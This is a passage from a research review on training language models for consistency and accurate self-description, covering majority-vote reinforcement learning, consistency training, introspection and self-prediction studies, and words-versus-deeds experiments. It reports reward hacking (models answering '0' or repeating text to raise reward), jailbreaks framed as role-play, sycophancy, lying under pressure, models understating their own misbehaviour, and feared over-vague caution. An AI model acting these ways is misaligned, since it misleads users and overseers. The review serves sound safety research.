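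He and colleagues conclude that training on a small set of test questions is a safe use of these rewards. That seems right for the model's general ability, but less so for its answers to those questions. These are the questions the user wants answered in test-time training, and the model may end up repeating the same wrong answer to any of them. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such training sometimes made a model worse at contest problems that its majority vote had solved beforehand.

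### Ways to delay or prevent collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies. Stopping early worked well because accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test set. They needed correct answers for only 1 per cent of the training problems to find that step, but this means the method no longer runs without an answer key.

Taking all the votes from the original model also made training more stable, with about the same accuracy. Since the labels no longer change, the model can't raise its reward by making every answer 0, but it can still learn the original model's errors. In Wilson and colleagues' set-up, labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but produced a much smaller share of the improvement that correct labels would give.

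The third remedy was to train on only the easiest third of the DAPO problems. This prevented collapse through three passes and gave about the same accuracy as training on the whole set with correct answers. The researchers could choose these problems without knowing the answers, by measuring how often the model's own answers agreed. But this selection would also keep any problem to which the model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer.

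Changing the source of the label can also help. *Co-rewarding* compares answers to a question with the majority answer to a rephrased version of it, which usually worked better than ordinary voting. But a model that always answered 0 would still earn full reward. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses software tools to check answers, so that a popular but false answer can lose the vote. The tools supply information that the model's answers don't contain, but the method works only where a tool can check the answer.

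### Enforcing logical relations

Agreement across repeated answers does not show whether answers to different questions are consistent with each other. In Davidson and colleagues' experiments, for example, models that had learned a changed fact still accepted the old version, which a logical rule could require them to reject.

Deductive closure training, which Akyürek and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies such rules to statements of fact. The model writes statements that follow from or contradict a starting statement, and estimates how likely each one is to be true. A program then finds the most probable set of true-or-false labels that contains no contradiction, and developers fine-tune the model on that set. Pres and colleagues compare this method to one round of moving the model towards the nearest consistent distribution.

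Adding related claims can correct a mistake or spread it. With only the two claims about the bridge, the most probable consistent set correctly accepts the 1932 opening and rejects the post-war one. Now add a third claim, that the bridge was already open when the war began in 1939. This follows from the 1932 date, but suppose the model gives it a probability of only 20 per cent. Multiplying the probabilities of the separate verdicts gives four consistent sets:

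| Opened in 1932 (80%) | Open in 1939 (20%) | Opened after the war (60%) | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | False | 6.4% |
| False | False | True | 9.6% |
| False | False | False | 6.4% |
| False | True | False | 1.6% |

The most probable set now includes the claim that the bridge opened after the war. The model would learn to reject the 1932 date, although it had given that date a probability of 80 per cent. If it had given the third claim 30 per cent instead of 20, the correct set would have been more probable, by 9.6 to 8.4. So logical rules are weak against shared mistakes, as is filtering answers and verdicts, and the rules can even make the model discard a correct answer that doesn't fit the others.

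*Internal coherence maximisation*, a method from 2025, searches for consistent labels across a set of examples. It might label hundreds of proposed answers to sums as right or wrong. Labels score higher when the model can easily predict them from the other labelled examples, and lose points for logical conflicts, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as right. The method repeatedly revises the labels to try to raise the score, and developers then fine-tune the model on the final labels.

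The penalty for conflicts matters because the model could easily predict labels that were all the same. But labels can be predictable and free of conflict without being true. For claims about health, labels that match popular belief might be as consistent with each other as labels that match the medical evidence. The method would then find whichever set of labels the model predicts more easily.

### Ignoring irrelevant changes to a prompt

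Text around a request can also change a model's response when it shouldn't. This happens with sycophancy, the tendency to favour whatever the user seems to believe. It also happens with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to fulfil a harmful request it would normally refuse, for example by presenting the request as part of a role-play.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) trained models to respond to a prompt the same way with or without added text that encourages sycophancy or attempts a jailbreak. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* compares two methods, one applied to the model's outputs and the other to its internal activations.

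To train on outputs, researchers first give the model a clean prompt x, such as "What is 2+2?", and record its response y, "4". They then add a misleading cue to the prompt, such as the statement that a maths expert usually answers 5, and fine-tune the model to respond to this new prompt x′ with y. Training maximises log π(y | x′), the log-probability that the model gives y in response to x′.

To train on activations, researchers run the model on both prompts and compare its activations over the words that the prompts share at the end. Training minimises the squared difference, ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖², with the clean prompt's activations, h(x), as the target, and does not directly score what the model writes.

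To reduce sycophancy, the researchers trained models on questions from three standard sets, adding a user's preference for a wrong answer. They then measured how often the models chose the user's suggested answer on a different set. Both methods made the models choose it less often. Fine-tuning on answers from an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did worse than training on the model's own outputs and damaged the trained model's abilities.

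The training data for jailbreaks consisted of harmful requests that the model refused when they were stated plainly but fulfilled when they were disguised. There were between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on the model. Training on outputs cut the share of harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Flash fulfilled on one test from 67.8 to 2.9 per cent. Training on activations reduced compliance by less, but had the advantage that it rarely made models more likely to refuse harmless requests.

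This is a large improvement on prompts that the models had not seen in training. The method also seems less likely to cause collapse than majority voting, because the model must match a particular response to each clean prompt, and a model that gave one answer to everything would fail to match most of them. The direction of training is also fixed, so the model can't become consistent by also complying with the plain harmful request.

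Training preserves any flaws in the model's response to the clean prompt. If the model gets a question wrong without any cue, it learns to give the same wrong answer even when a user suggests the right one. Developers also have to decide which changes to a prompt are irrelevant, because a model that learned to ignore what users say about themselves would be more consistent but less useful. A user's guess about a sum shouldn't affect the answer, but a patient's remark about an allergy should change medical advice.

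In Gemma 3 4B, training on outputs taught the model to respond to the two prompts in the same way but pushed their activations further apart. Training on activations brought the activations closer together but hardly raised the probability of the target response. So a model can learn to give matching outputs without processing the two prompts more similarly.

### Too vague to contradict itself

A model can also avoid contradictions by committing to very little. If it answers every question about MSG with "it depends on the person", its answers agree with each other but tell the user almost nothing. Pres and colleagues warn that consistency training could make models overly cautious in this way. They don't report an experiment in which this happened, but the bridge example shows how it could, since a model that rejects every claim is perfectly consistent.

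Other rewards have led models to produce uninformative outputs for a related reason. He et al. tested several rewards for confidence. One multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. Each extra token lowers this product, so the model learned to give answers that were too brief. Two others rewarded low average uncertainty per token, and the model learned to repeat itself because repeated text is easy to predict. In both cases, the model raised its reward without getting better at the problems.

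Pres and colleagues propose two safeguards against such solutions. Developers could train for consistency together with ordinary objectives that reward helpful and specific answers, or they could add consistency training at the end, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

Shafayat and colleagues included a small drift penalty, and their model still collapsed. None of the strengths that He and colleagues tried reliably prevented collapse. The penalty can slow the move towards a shared error, but it doesn't change which answer earns the most reward, and a penalty strong enough to prevent that error would also prevent much of the useful learning.

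Rewarding helpful and specific answers should discourage vagueness, but it would do less about specific errors, like the 10-cent answer, unless whoever judges helpfulness also notices that the answer is wrong. Pres and colleagues advise using human feedback sparingly, because people can be persuaded by an explanation that only sounds plausible. They also recommend testing models trained for consistency for signs of deception, partly because strong pressure to be consistent might lead a model to form a stable representation of itself.

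## Training self-descriptions to fit behaviour

Training a model's answers to agree with each other can leave them all wrong in the same way, but developers can check a self-description against what the model does. If a model says it rarely gives in when a user disputes a correct answer, they can put it in that situation a hundred times, count how often it gives in, and train it to report the count.

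Such training rewards only the description, but it can also change the behaviour because the same weights produce both. A description can also be accurate without drawing on any information about the particular model. For example, a model's statement that it rarely gives in may be based only on how AI assistants generally behave.

### Which words an answer and its explanation depend on

A model's explanation of its answer can sound reasonable but draw on different parts of the question than the answer did. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) trained models to reduce this mismatch. They gave two Llama models multiple-choice questions, then showed each model its answer and asked why it chose it.

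To find out which words mattered, the researchers calculated an attribution for each token of the question, a number showing how much that token contributed to the model's output. They scored the output by its log-probability:

log P(y | x) = Σ log P(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here x is the input, y is the output, y_t is the output token at position t, and y_<t is the part of the output before that token. The main method, LIME, makes 500 copies of the input with different tokens blanked out and fits a linear formula to the changes in this score. If blanking out "windy" makes the answer much less probable, "windy" gets a high attribution. A second method, layer integrated gradients, adds up how sensitive the score is to each token as the input changes gradually from blank to complete.

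The method computes attributions, which estimate how much each word in the question contributed to the output, for both the answer and the explanation. It counts the explanation as consistent if the two sets of attributions are similar. This measures which words made the explanation probable, not which words it describes as important, so an explanation could score well even if it stated that the model had guessed.

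Earlier work compared such lists by cosine similarity, which depends mostly on the largest attributions. Admoni and colleagues switched to Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the tokens:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

where d is the difference between a token's ranks in the two lists and m is the number of tokens. Suppose a question asks what weather fills a boat's sails, and four words have these attributions:

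| | windy | sails | boat | sea | Cosine with answer | Rank correlation with answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | | |
| Explanation A | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Explanation B | 8 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.2 |

Rank correlation clearly separates the two explanations, which cosine similarity barely distinguishes. The real data showed the same contrast. For Llama-3.1-8B on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, the worst, average and best of five explanations scored 7.7, 8.2 and 8.7 by cosine similarity, and 5.1, 18.5 and 31.8 by rank correlation (both multiplied by 100). Admoni and colleagues chose rank correlation because the wider spread gives a clearer training signal.

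A wider spread doesn't prove that the measure is better at identifying good explanations. In the example, explanation B agrees with the answer about the word that mattered most and loses points over words that hardly mattered. Noise also widens the spread. With 75 tokens to rank, the best of five random rankings would beat the worst by about 27 points on average, as large as the gap on ECQA.

### Training on the best and worst explanations

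For each training question, the researchers sampled five explanations of the model's answer. They took the one with the highest rank correlation as the preferred output and the one with the lowest as the rejected output, then applied preference optimisation. The table shows average rank correlations on new questions, multiplied by 100, using LIME:

| Model and questions | Before training | Trained model explains the original model's answers | Trained model explains its own answers |
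|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ECQA | 18.2 | 20.2 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Easy (science) | 12.0 | 15.0 | 14.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ECQA | 22.5 | 22.7 | 24.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ARC-Easy | 20.7 | 21.5 | 23.2 |

The gains are small, at two or three points on a scale that runs to 100, but they suggest that the preference pairs contained more than noise. Accuracy changed by about one point at most. When the researchers tested the trained models on two other sets of questions, the scores rose by 1.5 to 2.6 points. Admoni and colleagues report the same trend in a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but training had almost no effect there: the score for its worst explanations went from 10.83 to 10.87, and the median fell from 24.2 to 23.2.

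The last two columns help show what changed. The trained 8B model kept nearly all of its gain when it explained the original model's answers, so its explanations had moved towards those answers. The 3B model lost most of its gain in the same test, so its improvement seems to come largely from a change in what its answers depended on, even though training rewarded only explanations.

The researchers also fine-tuned the 8B model to imitate the preferred ECQA explanations, without showing it the rejected ones. Its average rank correlation fell from 18.2 to 10.7, whereas preference optimisation had raised it to 20.6. The researchers conclude that the model needs the contrast between a better and a worse explanation. This is plausible because two explanations of the same answer share most of their content and style. Preference optimisation concentrates training on the differences, while imitation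 reinforces everything in the preferred explanation, including any flaws.

This explains a lack of improvement better than it explains a drop of more than seven points, whose cause remains unclear. The result doesn't show that supervised fine-tuning can't teach consistency. It worked when Li, Shrivastava and colleagues trained models only on answers and verdicts that agreed, whereas here even the best of five explanations scored only about 31. The comparison also covers just one model and one set of questions.

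The gains depended on the attribution method. Training with integrated gradients changed the LIME scores by less than half a point. The two methods chose the same top explanation about 20 per cent of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60 per cent. Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement, but two random rankings of five explanations would, on average, agree just as much.

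The researchers cite an improvement in cosine similarity as evidence that the model did not just exploit quirks of one method. But both measures use the same attributions, so a quirk in them could raise both scores. The training made explanations more consistent under one definition of what an output depends on, and it is uncertain how closely that definition matches the reasons for the model's answers.

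### Predicting one's own output

Other researchers train models to make claims about themselves that an experiment can check. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about their own responses to hypothetical prompts. For example, they asked what the second character of a model's response would be if someone asked it to continue a list of countries. The model had to answer without first writing out the response or any reasoning. To check the answer, the researchers gave the model the actual prompt in a separate conversation.

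Before training, models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. After 30,000 training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of prompt rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

To test whether the model was using information that others lacked, the researchers trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, trained to predict Llama, was correct 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent on itself, and Llama scored 36.6 per cent on GPT-4o. Since each model predicted itself better than the other did, the difference can't be due to one being more capable. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples.

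Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training data included no questions about hypothetical prompts. Where the model's responses had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent, so they partly followed the change without further training on prediction.

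The researchers suggest that the model works out its response internally and then reports the requested property. This would explain why it had an advantage on short responses but failed to predict the tone of a film review or the main character of a story, which it would have to generate word by word. The advantage also disappeared on the more practical task of predicting whether a hint or a user's doubt would change Llama's answer. Llama was 74.5 per cent accurate, and GPT-4o was 76.5 per cent accurate.

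### Reporting decision weights

A correct prediction of an output doesn't explain why the model produces it. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained models to report how much weight they gave each factor in their decisions. The researchers first gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini new preferences by fine-tuning them on 5,000 choices made by 100 imaginary agents. One agent, "Macbeth", chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. Each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100, and Macbeth always took the flat with the higher weighted total. The training examples included the choices but not the weights.

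The models then made new choices for each agent, and the researchers used these choices to estimate the weights the models were applying to each attribute. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they weighed each attribute. The reports correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which had not learned the preferences, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. Common sense can't explain the difference, because the random weights were as likely to favour low ceilings as high ones.

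Next, the researchers trained the models to report the correct weights for 50 of the agents and tested them on the other 50. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Training on all 100 agents also improved reports about 100 new ones, for which the models had learned no special preferences and relied on their own assumptions. For these new agents, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

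Plunkett and colleagues, unlike Binder and colleagues, did not test whether a second model trained on the same choices could report the weights equally well. They take no position on whether their models introspect, and note that training on the choices might itself have taught a model to state the matching weights.

### Explaining internal computations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained a copy of a model to explain the original's behaviour, using the results of experiments on the original as the correct answers. In one task, they added a hint such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question and recorded whether removing it changed the original's answer. They trained the copy to predict whether the answer would change and what the new answer would be. In another, they replaced some of the original's internal activations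 with those from a different sentence and trained the copy to predict the effect on the output.

A trained copy of Qwen3-8B gave fully correct answers about Qwen3-8B in 83.4 per cent of the hint cases. A trained Llama-3.1-8B did so in 58.1 per cent, and the untrained Qwen model in 8.9 per cent. For replaced activations, the figures were 64.0, 54.1 and 5.0 per cent, respectively.

In a third task, the models had to describe what kinds of text activate a given internal feature of Llama-3.1-8B. The trained copy of that model scored 76.2 out of 100, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored between 63.9 and 74.1, depending on how the researchers converted the activations to fit it. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier version of the target model, scored 77.0. The advantage in this task therefore comes from having activations similar to the target's, which a closely related model can also have.

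The original model stayed fixed while a copy learned to explain it. This prevents training from changing the behaviour under study, but the trained copy therefore describes the original model, not itself. Developers who want explanations of a deployed model could keep the copy as a separate tool.

### Asking about AI agents in general

A model could describe itself correctly using only general knowledge about AI systems. To test for this, Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, used a generic-subject control, in which they asked a model the same question about "capable AI agents in general". If the answer about AI agents predicts the model's behaviour equally well, the self-description shows no special self-knowledge.

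They tested twelve model set-ups from six laboratories on nine evaluations of behaviour such as giving in to users, lying under pressure and breaking rules while using tools. Each evaluation covered a range of situations. For example, one measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, separately for each school subject. The models predicted these rates, and the researchers correlated the predictions with the measured rates across situations:

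| Source of the prediction | Given a description of the situation | Given the exact test items |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves (averaged) | 0.10 | 0.35 |

With the exact items, asking about AI agents in general worked about as well as asking the model about itself, since the difference between the correlations of 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error. The measured behaviour of other models predicted the model's behaviour much better than any of these answers, with a correlation of 0.53. Showing a model its own record on other situations gave a correlation of 0.19, while showing the same record to a separate model gave 0.28.

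The correlation of 0.04 may partly reflect denial rather than ignorance. Models often said they would misbehave in 0 per cent of cases, whatever the situation, and the scoring gives such constant answers a correlation of zero. For the harmful behaviours, models gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general when given only a description, and 9 points lower when shown the items. A developer who wants to forecast bad behaviour would therefore do better to ask models about AI agents in general than about themselves.

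A lack of differences between models does not explain the low scores. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that up to 97 per cent of the reliable variation on the tool-use evaluations was specific to a model, compared with only about 4 per cent on the question of which school subjects a model found hard. On the four evaluations suited to comparing models by size, reports from Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were not detectably better than those from smaller models.

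One objection to the generic-subject control is that a model asked about AI agents in general might simulate its own response to the items, so that its answer still draws on self-knowledge. Some evidence for this comes from a preliminary test in which models' predictions about a named other model fitted their own behaviour (0.28) better than that model's (0.21). But if such self-simulation were accurate, a model's answers should fit its own behaviour much better than other models' behaviour. In the main results, the fit was only slightly better (0.27 versus 0.25).

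The results are consistent with a little self-knowledge. After the researchers accounted for other models' behaviour, predictions from the exact items still correlated at 0.12 with the model's own behaviour. Some of this correlation could come from reading the items well, which requires no self-knowledge.

### Training on a record of one's own behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar then tried to teach self-knowledge to four models. They wanted to teach something a model could not work out from general knowledge of AI systems, so they chose the tendency to say yes, which varies between models. Suppose a model is asked whether it would enjoy an art museum and whether it finds art dull. If it says yes to questions like the first 80 per cent of the time and no to questions like the second 60 per cent of the time, it favours art 20 percentage points more often when that means saying yes.

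Each training example showed the model a batch of yes-or-no questions and asked how many out of 100 similar questions it would answer with yes. The correct response was the rate the researchers had measured. They tested the models on 40 categories of question left out of training and measured the behaviour again after training, because a model could learn to describe accurately how it used to behave and then behave differently.

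| Model | Fit to own behaviour before training | Fit to new behaviour after training | Fit to old behaviour after training | Average change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 27 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 12 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 4 points |

After training, every model predicted its own behaviour better, even on the stricter test, which compares predictions with the model's new behaviour. Training also changed the behaviour itself, most of all in Llama. According to the paper's text, the trained Llama partly describes its behaviour before training, but in the table this is true of Qwen, while Llama's predictions fit its new behaviour better than its old. The two Llama figures may have been swapped, because according to a note, its new behaviour was measured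 from a small sample, which should have lowered the correlation. Whether or not they were swapped, the two fits differ most for the models whose behaviour changed most.

Little of this carried over to the other evaluations. Averaged over those that could be scored, the models' descriptions of themselves improved by at most 0.04. Llama and Gemma became worse at predicting when they would give in to users. Predictions from the exact items got worse for three of the four models but improved for Gemma, from 0.20 to 0.48. About half of Gemma's gain came from one of the four evaluations.

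The main exception was DiscrimEval, which measures how a person's demographic group affects a model's decisions about them. The correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behaviour rose from 0 to 0.41. Part of the rise came from Gemma becoming more like other models, whose average behaviour now predicted Gemma's better by 0.12. Subtracting this leaves a net gain of 0.29. Blandfort and Pawar report net gains for all four models, but the gains for the other three are weak evidence. DeepSeek's self-reports improved by only 0.04, and most of its net gain of 0.14 comes from other models predicting its behaviour less well. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers exclude the Llama and Qwen results on DiscrimEval because the behaviour was too unreliable to score.

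In a variant, the models learned to predict only how their rate differed from the average of other models. The net gain on DiscrimEval rose to 0.40 for Gemma but was slightly negative for DeepSeek.

They also repeated Binder and colleagues' training with 30,000 examples about single responses. Llama's accuracy in predicting single responses rose from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent, and the three other models tested also improved. This did not help the models describe how they generally behave. Llama's score for those descriptions rose only from 0.18 to 0.19, and the other models' scores changed by 0.07 or less.

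### How well the positive results hold up

Binder and colleagues' result holds up best, though only for short responses. The second model is a demanding version of the generic-subject control because it has learned about the particular model, not just AI agents in general. The researchers also scored predictions against the trained model's new responses, so the result passes the re-measurement control. Blandfort and Pawar object that a second model learns from a limited set of examples and that other models' measured behaviour is a stronger baseline. The concern is fair, but extra examples had stopped helping in the one pair of models where Binder and colleagues checked. Binder and colleagues found no advantage in predicting when a model gives in, which also fits Blandfort and Pawar's results.

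Plunkett and colleagues take the random weights to rule out general knowledge as an explanation of their first results. General knowledge might still explain the improvement on ordinary preferences. Most people, and presumably most models, prefer larger flats, so training may have taught GPT-4o to state common preferences more precisely. Researchers could test this by asking it what weights a typical AI system would use. They would also need to check the reports against choices the models made after learning to report, since Plunkett and colleagues describe estimating the weights from choices made before then.

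Admoni and colleagues recalculated the attributions for the trained model's answers, so their gains pass the re-measurement control. They did not run an equivalent of the generic-subject control. The main noun in a question probably affects almost any answer and almost any explanation, so the two would show some agreement even without a link between them. Comparing an answer with another model's explanation of the same choice would show how much of the score is specific to the model.

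Blandfort and Pawar offer a hypothesis, which they haven't tested, for why models learn to describe single responses more easily than rates across many situations. While a model processes a prompt, its activations already contain information about the response, so training only has to connect that information to the description. A rate may not exist in the activations at any one moment, so the model would have to memorise it.

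Plunkett and colleagues' results complicate the idea, because a decision weight also describes a tendency across many choices, yet training on some agents improved reports about others. This may be because the model uses the weight every time it compares two flats, so the weight affects its activations during each choice. A rate of giving in to users need not affect each choice in this way. If so, training might help models describe the considerations they use in each decision, but not how often they decide a certain way.

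## What happens when only the statements or only the actions are trained

When Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama to report how often it says yes, its tendency to say yes also changed. Other researchers deliberately look for such side effects through one-sided training, in which they train only a model's statements or only its actions and check whether the other also changes.

If a single state drives both statements and actions, changing that state should change both. Suppose the walker who thinks the ice is thin drills a hole and finds that it is thick. She will now say it is thick and walk across it.

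### What spread can show

Suppose instead that someone pays the walker to say that the ice is thick. She may say so and still go round the pond, although a single belief had led to both her earlier remark and her route. Similarly, training a model to give a chosen answer could change whatever leads it to favour an opinion, or only how it replies when asked for that opinion. So if training changes a statement but not the action, the two may still have had a common source before training.

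Weak training can also hide a link between a model's statements and its actions. Suppose a model playing a summer camp counsellor has an 80 per cent chance of choosing a competitive game, and training it to speak in favour of co-operation lowers this to 60 per cent. The competitive game is still the most probable choice, so an experimenter who records only the model's most probable choice will see no effect.

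Spread can also be misleading. Training a model to say that children should co-operate makes words about co-operation more probable in general, so the model may then choose an activity in which children "work together" because of the wording alone. Similarly, a general change of tone can make every gloomy option more probable. Spread is better evidence of a shared state if it is specific to the trained attitude and reaches choices that don't resemble the training text.

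### Pairing a view with a choice

Xu and colleagues built the Words and Deeds Consistency Test from 1,225 pairs of questions. Each pair has a word question about the model's view and a deed question that describes a situation and offers two actions, one for each view. In one pair, the word question is whether children should learn to compete or to co-operate. In the deed question, the model is a camp counsellor choosing between an individual obstacle race and a team-building challenge.

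The pairs cover 509 opinions from debate collections, 115 personal values, 500 moral principles and 101 ideas from an economics textbook. The researchers kept only opinions on what someone should do, because other opinions need not lead to any action. GPT-4 wrote the deed questions by inventing a character with the power to decide, an event that forces a decision, and the two actions to choose between. Two graduate students checked the results and rewrote about 15 per cent of them.

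A model that guesses would match its view to its action half the time. Of the 12 models tested, GPT-4 Turbo did best at 76 per cent, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 66. The other ten were five models before and after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The table gives two scores for each, in per cent:

| Model | Matching choices | Similar probabilities |
|---|---|---|
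| Mistral-7B | 63 → 66 | 97 → 73 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 65 → 54 | 83 → 76 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50 → 49 | 96 → 56 |
| Llama-3-8B | 61 → 64 | 97 → 82 |
| Llama-3-70B | 67 → 73 | 96 → 81 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that post-training makes the inconsistency worse, but only the second score supports this. Matching choices became more common in three of the five models. The second score compares the probabilities a model gives to the two options in each question, and it tends to be higher when the model is undecided. A model that gives one view 55 per cent and the matching action 45 chooses opposite sides but scores 99. With 95 and 5, it makes the same two choices but scores 29. Some of the drop in this score may therefore mean only that the models became more decided.

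Some mismatches are not real contradictions. In one example, the stated view is that all children should be required to finish their education before starting work. In the supposedly inconsistent action, a career counsellor guides a struggling student towards training that leads to an early job. Someone could favour the legal requirement and still give that advice where no such law exists.

### Reversing one side

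For the one-sided experiments, Xu and colleagues used the questions about opinions and personal values, which have no right answers. They recorded each model's original choices, then trained it to give the opposite answers to either the word questions or the deed questions. They used supervised fine-tuning followed by preference optimisation, each with four passes through the data.

What a shared state predicts depends on whether the two answers agreed at the start:

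| Original view | Original action | Trained view | Predicted action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | Obstacle race | Co-operate | Changes to team challenge |
| Compete | Team challenge | Co-operate | Stays team challenge |

When Xu and colleagues post-trained Mistral-7B and ChatGLM3-6B on only the statements or only the actions, the trained side changed far more often than the untrained side. Many untrained answers also moved the wrong way, as if the model in the second row had switched to the obstacle race. The researchers take this as support for their hypothesis that the knowledge behind a model's words and the knowledge behind its actions are not in "a unified space".

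The answers that moved the wrong way are the more interesting result, because weak training should leave the untrained side unchanged, not reverse it. But any fine-tuning can change a choice that the model barely favoured, and the models without post-training were often close to indifferent. Training a copy of the model on its original answers and counting the changes would show how many answers change anyway.

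The training also reversed hundreds of answers on unrelated topics. No single attitude could account for them all, so the easiest solution may have been to memorise each new answer separately. Xu and colleagues found that views which changed early in each phase of training were more likely to match the model's actions afterwards. They suggest that beliefs which are hard to change spread less. The same pattern could arise if the early changes involved weakly held views, whose matching actions were also easy to change.

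Training Mistral-7B-Instruct on statements and actions together, using newly written pairs, raised its consistency to 86 per cent, but this result can't show whether one affects the other.

### Personality questionnaires

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave models standard questionnaires about personality and self-control. After post-training, six small models described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic, and most of their answers varied less between runs. The study can't show whether their behaviour also changed, because the researchers gave the behavioural tasks only to post-trained models. Post-training also covers many kinds of output, so it doesn't train only statements or only actions.

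The researchers tested whether self-reports predicted behaviour in 12 post-trained models. The tasks included a card game that measures risk-taking and a test of whether a model changes its answer to a moral dilemma when a user disagrees. Only about 24 per cent of the links between a self-reported trait and behaviour on a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52 per cent matched the direction found in people, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

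This is weaker evidence of a disconnect than it seems. A model's self-reports could predict its behaviour well, but in a different direction from the one seen in people. The researchers also analysed each model separately, comparing its outputs across prompts, repeated runs and randomness settings. In that analysis, a model that always reports high agreeableness and always gives in to users would show no correlation, because neither score varies.

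Persona prompts give a more direct test, although they change the model's instructions and not its weights. Han and colleagues used three styles of prompt to tell the models to be agreeable or self-controlled. They measured how well each score predicted whether the persona was present, where a coefficient of 0 means it didn't predict this at all. For the agreeable persona, the coefficients were about 3.6 to 4.4 for self-reported agreeableness and −0.05 to 0.32 for the tendency to give in to the user. The self-control persona also changed self-reports but had no detectable effect on risk-taking.

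A model can adjust its self-report by recognising what a question is about. A prompt that calls the model agreeable nearly supplies the answers to a questionnaire about agreeableness. *The Personality Illusion* doesn't separate this effect from a deeper change, but *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) offers some evidence that the effect exists. In four pairs of models, instruction tuning, a common part of post-training, made answers to a values questionnaire depend more on which value each item was about. On average, the share of variation in the answers explained by that value rose from 42 to 61 per cent. The effect was smaller in all four pairs when the researchers reworded the items to make the value less obvious.

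### Lowering one value at a time

In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) found that the effects of training spread further when they trained a model's statements about a single value. They had three models rate how much statements about ten values, such as security or achievement, motivated them. For each value, they then fine-tuned a separate copy of each model to rate that value's statements 1 out of 6 and keep its usual ratings for the other nine. They also trained a control copy on the usual ratings for all ten, so that comparing the other copies with it removes the general effects of fine-tuning.

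The copies next judged posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, the writer has just got out of debt and refuses to lend a friend a large sum. A model that gives less weight to security should be more likely to blame the writer.

On average, the verdicts shifted in the expected direction by 5.1 points for Falcon3 7B, 10.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 18.5 for Qwen3 8B. The results varied widely between values. Lowering security moved Qwen's verdicts by 60.7 points, while lowering conformity moved all three models' verdicts slightly in the opposite direction to the one expected.

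The training method mattered a great deal. Preference optimisation on the same value statements produced average shifts of 1.1, −3.6 and 0.3 points, so a study using only this method would have found almost no spread.

The score is flawed, though, because it gives a neutral verdict half the credit of the expected one and subtracts full credit for the opposite one. A model evenly split between blaming and excusing people would gain 50 points by becoming neutral about everything. The failure for conformity suggests a general drift towards neutrality is not the whole explanation.

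### Training brief reactions

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from Beck's cognitive model, the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy. Beck's theory holds that people's core beliefs about themselves shape how they react, what they notice and how they cope. If training a language model on one kind of reaction instils such a belief, its other kinds of reaction should change too.

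The researchers used six beliefs in opposite pairs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. For each belief, GPT-4o wrote about 343 short replies to questions such as "What went through your mind?" after an everyday event. The events and questions were the same for every belief, and the replies rarely named the belief. The researchers trained a separate version of each model on each set of replies.

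They tested the models on situations written by clinicians, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. The main analysis covered five levels of the theory that were absent from the training questions: descriptions of oneself, rules for living, coping, attention and memory, and explanations of events. They counted the reply with the highest average log-probability per token as the model's choice.

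Before training, the average share for each belief was 16.7 per cent by definition. The table shows how many percentage points the trained belief gained, averaged over the six beliefs:

| Model | All five levels | Descriptions of oneself | Coping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.9 | 25.0 | 11.1 |
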